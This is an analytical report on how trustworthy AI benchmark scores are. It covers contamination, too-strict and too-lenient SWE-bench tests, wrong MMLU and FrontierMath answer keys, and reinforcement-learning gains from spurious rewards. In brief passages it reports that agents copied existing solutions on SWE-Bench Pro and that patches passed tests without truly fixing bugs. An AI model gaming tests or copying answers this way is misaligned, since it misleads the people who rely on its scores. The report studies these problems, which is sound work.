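A more basic problem with the comparison of public and private benchmarks is that only four of the 60 were private. If secrecy made no difference and about 48% of all benchmarks were saturated, there would still be a 7% chance that none of the four private ones was. By this simple calculation, the result would have missed the usual 5% standard for significance even if no private benchmark had been saturated, so the study's finding of no difference is not evidence that secrecy has no effect.

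The study also measured how close together the top scores were at one time, not how quickly they had risen. Contamination could bring scores closer together if every developer's model had seen the test, or spread them out if only some had. Keeping a benchmark secret also cannot stop developers from tuning their models to its style once they know what its questions are like. The study's findings could therefore be consistent with contamination explaining a lot of the rise in scores or very little of it. The comparison of GSM8K with GSM1k is the better evidence, though it covers only one test.

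Haimes and colleagues suggest that the makers of new benchmarks withhold some of the questions, compare models' scores on the public and private parts, and retire the benchmark when the scores diverge. If the makers choose the private questions at random, the two parts will differ in difficulty only by chance, so nobody has to write a comparable test years later and argue about whether it is equally difficult.

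## Faulty tests and answer keys in benchmarks

A benchmark with secret questions can still give misleading scores if answers are marked wrongly. A grader is the program, answer key, person or model that decides whether an answer is correct, and a grader error is a wrong decision. Graders that are too strict reject correct work and make a model look worse than it is, while graders that are too lenient accept wrong or incomplete work and make it look better.

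A benchmark can have both faults at once, and they don't simply cancel out. Suppose a model solves a share c of the tasks, and the grader rejects a share r of its correct solutions and accepts a share a of its wrong ones. Then

score = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)a

If a benchmark's grading rejects 10% of correct solutions and accepts 10% of wrong ones, a weak model that solves 10% of the tasks scores 18%, and a strong model that solves 90% scores 82%. The grading errors shrink the difference between them from 80 points to 64. Lenient grading distorts the scores of weak models most, because they have more wrong answers for it to accept, while strict grading distorts the scores of strong models most.

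The best-documented cases come from software benchmarks, where the grader is a set of small programs.

### From a bug report to a scored task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built from the history of real software projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users post issues, which are bug reports or feature requests. A developer may answer with a pull request, a proposed change to the code that often includes new tests. These tests run the software and check that it does what the developer intended.

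The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the tests. They then ran the new tests with and without the developer's fix, and kept a task only if at least one test failed without the fix and passed with it. That left 2,294 tasks.

A model gets the text of the issue, about 195 words on average, and the code from before the fix, about 438,000 lines. It must write a patch, a set of edits to the code, without seeing the tests. The grader applies the patch and runs the tests that failed before the developer's fix and passed after it. It also runs older tests to check that the patch has not broken anything else. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

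This makes the tasks realistic and the marking automatic, but the developers wrote the tests to check their own fixes. Such a test may require a detail found only in the original fix, or miss a mistake that the original developer did not make. For 60% of the tasks, a single test checks whether the patch resolves the issue.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of a test that is too strict. A user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reported that a function ignored one of its settings. The test requires the function to warn that the setting will be removed, in wording the developers agreed on in a discussion the model cannot read.

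OpenAI had three developers, from a group of 93, check each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and rejected a task if any of the three saw a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so easier tasks don't fully explain the increase. The developers rated whether the issue was clear and whether the tests would reject valid solutions, but had no scale for whether the tests would accept wrong ones.

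### Correct fixes that fail

By early 2026 the highest score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, and progress had slowed. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, all of which had passed a review by three people in 2024.

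In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. One of these tasks comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of a program. A user complained that the diagrams left out type hints, which are notes stating what kind of data a variable holds. The developer who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests begin by importing a function of that name, although the issue doesn't mention it. A model that makes the diagrams show type hints correctly will still fail if it gives its function a different name or doesn't need one, because the tests crash before checking any diagrams.

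In another 18.8%, the tests checked for requirements that were not in the issue. For example, a developer of sympy, a mathematics library, had fixed three bugs with one pull request. The model receives the report of only one bug but is tested on all three. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

### A ceiling that was too low

The audit implies a limit on honest scores. Since 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, a model that could pass none of them would score at most

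(500 − 82) / 500 ≈ 84%

That is only 3 points above the record, which would leave models few more tasks to pass, but the real limit may be higher. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If all 31 are among the 82, the limit is at least 90%.

A model could pass some of these tasks by guessing. The name `get_annotation` follows the same pattern as `get_visibility`, another function that pylint's tests import, so a model that imitates the surrounding code might choose the right name. OpenAI suspects that GPT-5.2 remembered the published fixes, and there is direct evidence of this, though only for one task. That task's tests require a new setting called `edit_only` in Django, a framework for building websites. The issue doesn't explicitly ask for the setting, but GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the setting was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", which are versions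 of Django.

OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced a Django login fix from a fragment of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word from the file that another fix had changed. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash described the bug and wrote out the corrected line. OpenAI selected these examples and does not say how many of the 500 fixes each model could recall. It reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but gives no figure.

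OpenAI concluded that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in real software work. This could be true of the most recent gains, because the 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points and the record had risen by 6 points in six months. But recall explains that rise only if the earlier record-holders could not recall the same fixes, which OpenAI did not show. The evidence has much less bearing on the earlier rise from 33% to 75%.

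### Wrong fixes that pass

OpenAI's audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that were too easy to pass. Other researchers looked for such tests by examining patches that had passed.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) noticed that SWE-bench ran only the test files that the original pull request had changed. When they ran each project's full set of tests on patches from three coding tools, 7.8% of the patches that had passed failed. They then used a language model to write tests that would reveal differences in behavior between a tool's patch and the developer's fix, and inspected a sample of the patches that differed. From both checks, they estimate that wrong patches had inflated the tools' scores by about 6 percentage points.

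In one of their examples, sympy wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic simplification turned off. The tool's patch removed the error by skipping the check whenever simplification was off. The patch passed the tests, even though sympy would now accept points that had imaginary coordinates.

Estimates of the problem depend on how hard researchers look for it. *UTBoost* (2025) reports that extra tests and a corrected program for reading test results exposed 169 wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified. The leading agent's score fell only from 55% to 53.6%. (An agent is a model combined with software that lets it run commands and edit files.) In *SWE-ABS* (2026), Yu, Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 write wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously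 passing patches from the 30 best agents, or about one in five. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

The new tests also need scrutiny. Yu and colleagues checked them by hand and found that 53 of the 500 sets were too strict because they required details of the developer's own fix. They corrected those sets before reporting the scores above. Their leading example is still debatable. In a Django issue about how to pass a password to a database program, 25 patches fail the new test because they don't convert a password stored as a number into text. The developer's fix does, but the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords. An engineer could reasonably call the conversion a hidden requirement, which is what OpenAI objected to in the sympy task with three bugs.

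Yu and colleagues retested only patches that had passed, so their corrections could only lower scores, while OpenAI's could only raise them. The top agent originally passed 394 of the 500 tasks, and 311 of its patches survived the stronger tests. If it had also written correct patches for all 82 tasks that OpenAI found flawed, and the old tests had rejected them all, it would have solved 393. Combining the two sets of corrections therefore puts its true score between 62% and 79%, with the published figure at the top of that range.

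A task can also be too easy because its description gives the solution. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an analysis of 251 patches that GPT-4 wrote for the original SWE-bench. In about a third of the cases, the issue text contained the complete solution.

### SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI advised other AI developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had built at Scale AI to avoid the known problems. The project developers' own fixes averaged 107 lines in four files, compared with 33 lines in the original SWE-bench. To discourage AI companies from training on the code, the team took its public tasks from projects whose licences restrict reuse. It also rewrote the issues, listed the requirements that the tests check, and named any functions that the tests expect, so a model would have known to call its function `get_annotation`.

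GPT-5 at high reasoning effort solved 25.9% of the 731 public tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions. But a list of requirements also tells the model what to build, so part of the drop may come from losing that guidance.

The best score then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Some of this rise came from the test setup. The 23.3% matches GPT-5's score at medium effort when Deng and colleagues limited it to 50 steps and $2 per task. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under those limits and 41.8% in their main results, for which they mention only the 50-step limit. The best model in the main results, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 43.6%. That is a fairer starting point, and it makes the rise about 37 points instead of 57.

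OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* (2026) reports. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks. In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task, and the count was 249. OpenAI puts the broken share at about 30% of the 731 tasks. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

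Some tests were too strict, and some enforced requirements the model could not infer. Other tests checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass. In the remaining cases, the instructions were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space where the hidden test required two, so a model that followed them would fail.

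If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model with a score of 80.3% must have passed some of them. It failed 19.7% of the tasks. Even if every failure was on a broken task, it passed the rest of the broken ones:

passes on broken tasks ≥ 80.3% + 30% − 100% ≈ 10 points

This is a minimum, because it assumes that the model solved every sound task. The two reviews give somewhat different figures:

| Review | Broken tasks | Fewest points from broken tasks | Tasks whose main flaw was weak tests |
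|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents and a researcher | 27.4% | 7.7 | 4.1% |
| Five engineers per task | 34.1% | 14.4 | 9.4% |

Weak tests let incomplete work pass, but by either count too few tasks had them as their main flaw to explain the whole result. Even if the model passed every one of those tasks, at least 4 or 5 points must have come from tasks with a different main flaw. Some of these may also have had weak tests, because the engineers often found several flaws in one task. In other cases the model must have met an unstated requirement by following the conventions of the surrounding code, making a lucky guess or recalling the published fix.

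Some of these passes were deserved, because a patch that passes an excessively strict test has usually fixed the bug too. The 10 points therefore represent passes that are weak evidence either way, and subtracting them all from the score would wrongly treat every one as a mistake.

Contamination on SWE-Bench Pro was less severe than on SWE-bench Verified, at least at first. In February, OpenAI found that models remembered some of the tasks, but none could reproduce a complete fix word for word. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that by April, OpenAI was publishing its SWE-Bench Pro score for GPT-5.5 with a note that labs had seen evidence of memorisation. Some agents also copied existing solutions instead of working out their own.

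Ganhotra adds that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks. Outsiders therefore cannot rescore models on the sound tasks alone to see how much the flaws affected the scores.

### Wrong answer keys

Multiple-choice tests have simpler graders, but their answer keys can still be wrong. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong lists wrong keys as one of three common faults, along with ambiguous questions and faulty marking.

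*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.5% of the questions in the MMLU exam contain errors. Reviewers checked a sample of questions by hand and found errors in 57% of those on virology. A faster way to find errors is to look for questions on which strong models agree with each other but disagree with the answer key.

EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a preprint of 1 December 2026 by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer, but it differed from the answer key. The key was wrong on 63 of these questions, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63.

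One question is about what happens to American net exports and GDP when somebody imports an entertainment system made in China. According to the answer key, both fall. All 12 models correctly answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. GDP doesn't change because it measures what a country produces. The purchase adds to consumer spending and subtracts the same amount from net exports.

Agreement between models is a good clue that a question or its key is faulty, but not proof. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes a similar check on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam. On seven questions, at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer and were marked wrong, and in six cases the question or its key was faulty. But most of the 160 questions that all 37 models failed had correct keys. Harder subjects call for more caution. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports that when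 eight candidate answers to difficult medical questions all agreed, they were wrong 79% of the time.

The method also misses many errors. Human reviewers had already corrected 85 keys among the 5,406 questions, and the 12 models had unanimously disagreed with only 34 of those 85. The method misses an error if even one model agrees with the wrong key. A model might agree because it makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, or because it has memorised the key.

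The 85 old corrections and the 29 new ones make 114 known wrong keys, or 2.1% of the questions. A model that answered everything correctly would lose about 2 points. That hardly affects a comparison between models that score 40% and 85%, but it could decide which of two leading models comes first.

In practice, wrong answer keys may not change how models rank, because they tend to lower all strong models' scores by about the same amount. *From Small to Large* (2026) found this when it audited the answer keys for a set of medical questions. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 612 of the keys, and a second reviewer tried to defend each key that Claude had flagged. Removing the 125 questions whose keys both reviewers rejected raised every model's score by 2 to 3 points and left the ranking of 12 models unchanged, except that it separated two that had been tied. The rise in scores is weak evidence that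 the keys were wrong, because 90 percent of the reviewed questions had been missed by at least one leading model, so removing a random selection of them would also have raised scores.

Errors are most common where few people can check the answers. FrontierMath is a set of research-level mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours each. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted them, but *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), from Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, reports errors in 42% of the problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. According to Digital Applied (2026), Epoch AI found that scores then rose for all models while the rankings stayed similar. The old scores had therefore mostly understated the models' ability. If every faulty problem had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician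 would have scored 58% on the old version.

### How much of the progress in coding is real

The audits leave little reason to trust small differences between coding scores, such as a lead of 2 or 3 points on SWE-bench Verified, because stronger tests can lower the leader's score by 16 points and its rank by four places. The choice of benchmark also affects rankings. The Decoder reports that when the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with another test in its index of coding agents, the score of OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76. That put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73.

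The large gains are much harder to attribute to faulty tests. In August 2024, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified under the original tests. By the end of 2025, the best agent solved 65.4% under the stronger tests of Yu and colleagues. This comparison favours the older model, because the stronger tests were applied only to the newer agent, and it still shows a gain of 32 points. Not all of that gain came from better models, since the software around a model also strongly affects its score. GPT-4's score on a smaller version of SWE-bench had ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the software.

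Memorization could also have contributed, since the fixes were public. Deng and colleagues provide a check on this with 276 tasks that they made from code bought from startups and never released. GPT-4o solved 3.6% of these tasks, and Claude Opus 4.1, a model from August 2025, solved 17.8%. The difference is far larger than chance would produce, and no model is likely to have seen the fixes. Judging by the low scores, these tasks were also much harder than the public ones, on which several models from the same period scored above 40%.

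In 2023 the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the original SWE-bench. It had no way to run code or search the project, so that figure is not a fair baseline for later agents. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a harder test, gives another measure of their progress. It presents 20 projects so long that an attempt uses 27 million tokens on average, with tests that reviewers had tried to cheat. In June 2026 the leading agents completed fewer than 30% of the projects. That figure is rough because each project is worth 5 percentage points, but Claude 2 could take in only 100,000 tokens at a time, so it could not have read the material.

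## Reasoning gains from reinforcement learning

Developers use automatic graders to test models and also to train them, rewarding the model for each answer the grader accepts. During 2025, many papers reported that this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, had greatly improved the mathematical reasoning of small open models. Some reported these gains with a single training problem or without an answer key, and in one case the rewards were assigned at random.

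Scores rose in these experiments, but some gains were measured against baselines that were too low, others could be due to chance, and researchers still disagree about how to explain the rest.

### How the training works

The most common method is called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe it in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward programs. The model writes several answers to the same problem, say eight. A program compares each final answer with the answer key and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

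advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The method then makes the tokens in the right answers slightly more likely and those in the wrong answers slightly less likely. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

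The program checks only the final answer, and nobody shows the model how to reach it, so the training can only strengthen what the model has already written at least once.

Errors in the marking weaken the lesson. If the program rejects a share r of right answers and accepts a share a of wrong ones, the difference in average reward that the model can learn from is

signal = 1 − r − a

Models can learn despite a lot of random error in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model scored 75.9% on the competition problems of MATH-500 after training with correct rewards, and 72.0% when the researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions. When they reversed half of the rewards, it learned nothing. This fits the formula, which gives a signal of 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Rewards assigned by coin flip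 also have a signal of zero, so a model should not learn anything from them.

### Gains from a coin flip

By mid-2025, several teams had reported large gains from training with very little information. Yiping Wang and colleagues trained a model on a single problem. Zuo and colleagues used no answer key and rewarded the answer the model gave most often. Other teams rewarded a model for being confident. Most of this work used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, often Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised for mathematics.

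In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how bad a reward could be and still improve a model's score. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with different rewards and measured its score on MATH-500, which started at 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29.1 points. Rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, and assigning rewards by coin flip raised it by 21.4. Rewarding any answer in a box, the format the prompt asked for, raised it by 13.8.

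A gain of 21 points on 500 questions is far too large to result from chance in the selection of questions. The ranking of the rewards is less certain because it depends on when training stops. After 150 steps, the format reward had raised the score by 22.0 points and the coin-flip reward by 15.6, but after 300 steps the coin-flip reward had produced the larger gain.

Shao and colleagues then repeated the experiment with eight more models. Llama models from Meta and OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI gained little from spurious rewards (those unrelated to whether the answer is right), and some got worse. The one-problem and majority-vote methods similarly worked on Qwen models and usually failed on the others. Any claim about a training method that rested on Qwen alone was therefore in doubt, whatever the explanation for the coin-flip result.

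Researchers have proposed three main explanations for the Qwen results. The training may strengthen a useful habit the model already had, it may help the model recall test answers it had memorised, or Qwen may be so good at mathematics that almost any training improves it.

### Strengthening an old habit

Rewards assigned by coin flip give no information about which answers are right, but GRPO can still change the model in a consistent direction because of a limit called clipping. If a token's probability has moved more than a set amount, typically 20%, from its value at the start of an update round, GRPO ignores rewards that would push it further away but still applies rewards that would push it back.

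Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) work through two cases in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6. Random rewards may carry it past either limit, but the method then tends to push it back, so there is no overall drift. A token with a probability of 0.85 has limits at 0.68 and 1.02. Because no probability can exceed 1, it can never pass the upper limit, so the method pushes it back up after a large fall but never back down after a rise. Over many rounds, this makes likely tokens likelier, regardless of the rewards.

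Shao and colleagues tested this by turning clipping off in three different ways. The coin flip produced its usual gain of about 21 points with clipping but no reliable gain in 650 steps without it, although some runs improved by luck. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a much simpler setting, a choice between two equally good options. GRPO drifted towards whichever option had been more likely at the start, but an older method without these adjustments did not. *Spurious Rewards* at first left the exact mechanism to future work, but Shao and colleagues present clipping as their explanation in the February 2026 revision.

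Making a model's likely behaviour more likely raises its score only if that behaviour tends to produce correct answers. Shao and colleagues found such a behaviour in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which often writes Python code while solving a problem, although it cannot run the code. For example, when asked for the distance between two points, it wrote a short program, generated the program's output itself (10.816653826391969, which is correct) and converted this to the exact answer, 3√13.

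Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 answers contained code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time and the rest 28.0% of the time. After training with the coin flip, as many as 95.6% contained code. If the two accuracy figures had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the score to

0.956 × 60.9% + 0.044 × 28.0% ≈ 59.5%

That is a gain of 10 points, just under half of the 21.4. This estimate is rough because the problems the model first solved in words may differ from those it solved with code.

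Stronger evidence comes from prompting the model to use code. When Shao and colleagues made it begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15.0 points without any training. The same opening lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 21.6 points. When the researchers withheld rewards from answers that contained code, the format reward stopped working, as the explanation predicts, but rewarding wrong answers worked as well as before on MATH-500. Code therefore explains only part of the gains, and Shao and colleagues present it as one example of a habit that training can strengthen, along with avoiding repetition.

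The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, by comparison, was less accurate when it wrote code. It did so in 92.2% of its answers, and 39.9% of those were correct, compared with 61.5% of the others. Shao and colleagues report that every reward except the coin flip clearly improved this model. One would expect this result if a coin flip merely strengthens whatever a model already tends to do.

### Recalling the test

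Wu and colleagues suspected contamination, so they checked whether models could complete truncated test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems, while Llama did so for 2.4%.

Qwen2.5-7B was given only the start of one problem, which asked how many whole numbers n greater than 1 have some property. It supplied the missing property, that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. The model could not have inferred that property from the opening words. On LiveMathBench problems released in May 2025, after the Qwen2.5 models came out, neither Qwen2.5-Math-7B nor Llama completed any problem exactly.

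The problem also appeared in Qwen3, the generation after Qwen2.5. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave models only the first 80% of each question. Qwen3-14B-Base answered 58.2% of the MATH-500 questions correctly and none of the AIME 2025 questions.

This shows that Qwen models had seen much of MATH-500, but not that recall caused the gains. Shao and colleagues' results on newer problems provide some evidence that it did. On AIME 2024, coin-flip rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and rewards for correct answers by 15.3. On AIME 2025, which took place after the model's training data ended, the rewards not based on correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each exam has only 30 questions, though, and the newer one may have been too hard for the model's existing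 methods to help.

Two findings suggest that recall is not the whole explanation. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when the numbers in familiar problems changed, which it could not have done by repeating stored answers. A later study found the largest gains from spurious rewards on two tests, one of which was Minerva Math, a set of 272 problems. Yet when Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each Minerva Math problem, it completed only 0.4% of the problems. Minerva Math may still be contaminated, but there is little sign of it.

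### Model strength and a clean test

The third explanation is that Qwen2.5 was good enough at mathematics to improve even from noisy training. Wu and colleagues reasoned that if this were true, spurious rewards should also work on problems that Qwen could not have seen. They wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps, built from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions with five steps, or 700 with ten, and tested it on 300 others.

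Many answers were long decimals that the model almost never got exactly right, so an all-or-nothing reward would have been zero nearly every time. Wu and colleagues gave partial credit instead. For a model's answer a and a true value b,

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

An answer of 99.5 when the true value is 100 therefore earns 1 − 0.25 − 0.0025, or about 0.75. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to |b| to avoid dividing by zero.)

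With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced small gains at most, which faded as the expressions grew from five steps to ten. When Wu and colleagues gave worse answers higher rewards, performance collapsed. They conclude that contamination explains the gains on MATH-500.

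The experiment is good evidence against the simplest form of the strength explanation, that noise improves a strong model on any mathematics. It is much weaker evidence on whether the gains come from recall or habit, because random arithmetic differs from MATH-500 in more than being new. It has no words to interpret or theorems to apply, and writing code without running it does little to help calculate a long decimal.

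Wu and colleagues' account of clipping suggests another confound. They found that the model's tokens had a typical probability of about 0.5 on ten-step expressions. Clipping has little effect at that level, so coin-flip rewards should fail on any task where the model is this unsure, whether or not the problems had leaked.

### Looking inside the model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training with spurious rewards to find the mechanism inside the model. They concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of memorised answers.

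Their main experiment restored parts of those three layers to their state before training. On MATH-500 questions they classed as leaked, accuracy fell from 98% to 86%, and on Minerva Math it fell from 88% to 72%. Accuracy hardly changed on questions they classed as stable, so the intervention had not just damaged the model. They found no similar pattern in Llama.

The weak point is how they decided which questions had leaked. They counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. But a model that had learned to write more code, or to put its answers in the right format, would also get new questions right. The experiment therefore locates something that matters for newly solved questions but doesn't show that it is memory. The classification was also unstable. When Yan and colleagues ran this experiment, the model before training solved 78% of the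 MATH-500 questions it had supposedly failed.

In a second experiment, Yan and colleagues trained a detector to recognise questions that seemed to trigger recall, and weakened 50 neurons in layer 19 whenever it flagged one. It flagged 79 of 128 newly solved MATH-500 questions, but none of the 30 questions in AIME 2025 and none of 100 from LiveMathBench. With those neurons weakened, the model got 19 of the 128 wrong. That supports the idea that contamination played some role, but the other 109 answers stayed correct. Yan and colleagues say that the shortcut is partly spread over other layers, and that their evidence covers only one family of models.

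The question remains open partly because the explanations overlap. Wu and colleagues also attribute the coin-flip gains to clipping, so both camps agree that training made already likely tokens more likely. They disagree about whether those tokens were part of a method or a memorized answer, though for some problems they may have been both. When Qwen completed truncated problems, its solutions often included valid Python code, so its habit of writing code may itself come from worked solutions in the training data. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds the possibility that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied the model's answers are.

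A new set of problems that matched MATH-500 in topic and difficulty, as GSM1k matched GSM8K, would help show whether recall is the main cause of the gains. If training with coin-flip rewards raised scores equally on the old and new problems, recall could not be the main cause. LiveMathBench and AIME 2025 are new, but they are much harder for these models than MATH-500.

### Baselines that were too low

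Much of the gain that these theories are meant to explain may not have needed any training. In *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) compared the untrained model's score in each of seven popular reinforcement learning papers with the score from Qwen's developers or from standardised tests. In most of the papers the starting score was too low, and in several the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had in those other evaluations.

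*Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven, gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B a starting score of 49.4% on MATH-500, but Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3%, and two other teams had reported 63.6% and 64.8%. The gains shrink with the higher baseline, as the table shows.

| Reward | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Most common answer | 76.5% | 27.1 | 12.2 |
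| One training problem | 75.4% | 26.0 | 11.1 |
| Wrong answers | 73.5% | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Coin flip | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Answer in a box | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 |

The last column is not a fair comparison either, as a reader pointed out in the comments on the post, because the better test setup might also have raised the trained models' scores. If it had added 15 points to every score, the gains would be as large as before. Chandak and colleagues replied that they could not check because, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models were not public.

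An equal increase for every model is unlikely, however, because it would raise the model trained with correct rewards to about 93%. The reader gave a figure of a little over 80% for the version that Alibaba had carefully trained to follow instructions, on the full set of problems that MATH-500 comes from. The true gain from the coin flip is therefore probably closer to 6.5 points than to 21.4. The reader's final verdict, that the papers had not provided enough evidence for their conclusions, is fair, but it does not show that the conclusions were false.

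A low baseline can come from a wrong answer format, a program that fails to find the answer in the model's text, poor settings or a tight limit on length, but for Qwen the prompt mattered most. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, a set of markers that developers put around a user's message, greatly lowered the scores of the Qwen base models, which lack the chat versions' extra training on conversations. Without the template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already scored about as well as it did after reinforcement learning with the template. The training had largely taught the model to handle the template.

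Shao and colleagues noticed this sensitivity themselves. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, they report that adding irrelevant text to the prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. That gain is nearly as large as the one from 300 steps of training with meaningless rewards.

The same model's starting score can differ even more between papers. Qwen2.5-7B began at 41.6% on MATH-500 in Shao and colleagues' experiments and at 4.8% in the study of reversed rewards that Gupta and Joshi cite. A method that brought the model to 72% would seem to add about 30 points in one paper and 67 in the other.

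Despite these findings, reinforcement learning can still help. Training with correct rewards scores 14 points above the higher baseline, and in Wu and colleagues' experiment it improved performance on problems the model could not have memorised. But if a better prompt produces most of a gain, the training has made an existing ability easier to use, and the claim that it improved the model's reasoning is too strong.

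### Thirty questions and too few runs

Many papers measured their gains on AIME 2024, where chance alone makes a model's score uncertain by about 9 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several small models that other teams had trained further with reinforcement learning. Most of them started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek had trained on solutions written by its much larger model R1. On AIME 2024, every improvement over that starting model was within the range of scores the starting model itself got across different runs.

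Differences in test settings added to the uncertainty. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, moved scores by up to 15 points. The original papers used different temperatures and length limits, and averaged scores over anywhere from 1 to 64 runs.

Some gains survived, and Hochlehnert and colleagues found that Open Reasoner-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning, did well throughout. Reinforcement learning also produced larger gains in Qwen2.5-Math models, although the resulting models often scored below Alibaba's own instruction-trained versions. Training on worked solutions from a stronger model gave the most consistent improvements, including on newer tests.

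The retests show that the evidence for these methods was weak, but they can't rule out modest improvements. A real gain can fall within the spread of single runs, because an average over many runs is much more precise than any one of them. With only 30 questions, even a true gain of 5 points will usually not be statistically significant.

Tu and colleagues later ran a similar check, using the same settings for every model and averaging 32 runs for each. The table shows their AIME 2024 results.

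| Model | Reported score | Score in the standard test |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | 46.7% | 30.9% |
| STILL-3-1.5B | 39.3% | 31.5% |
| Polaris-7B-Preview | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.1% | 38.5% |
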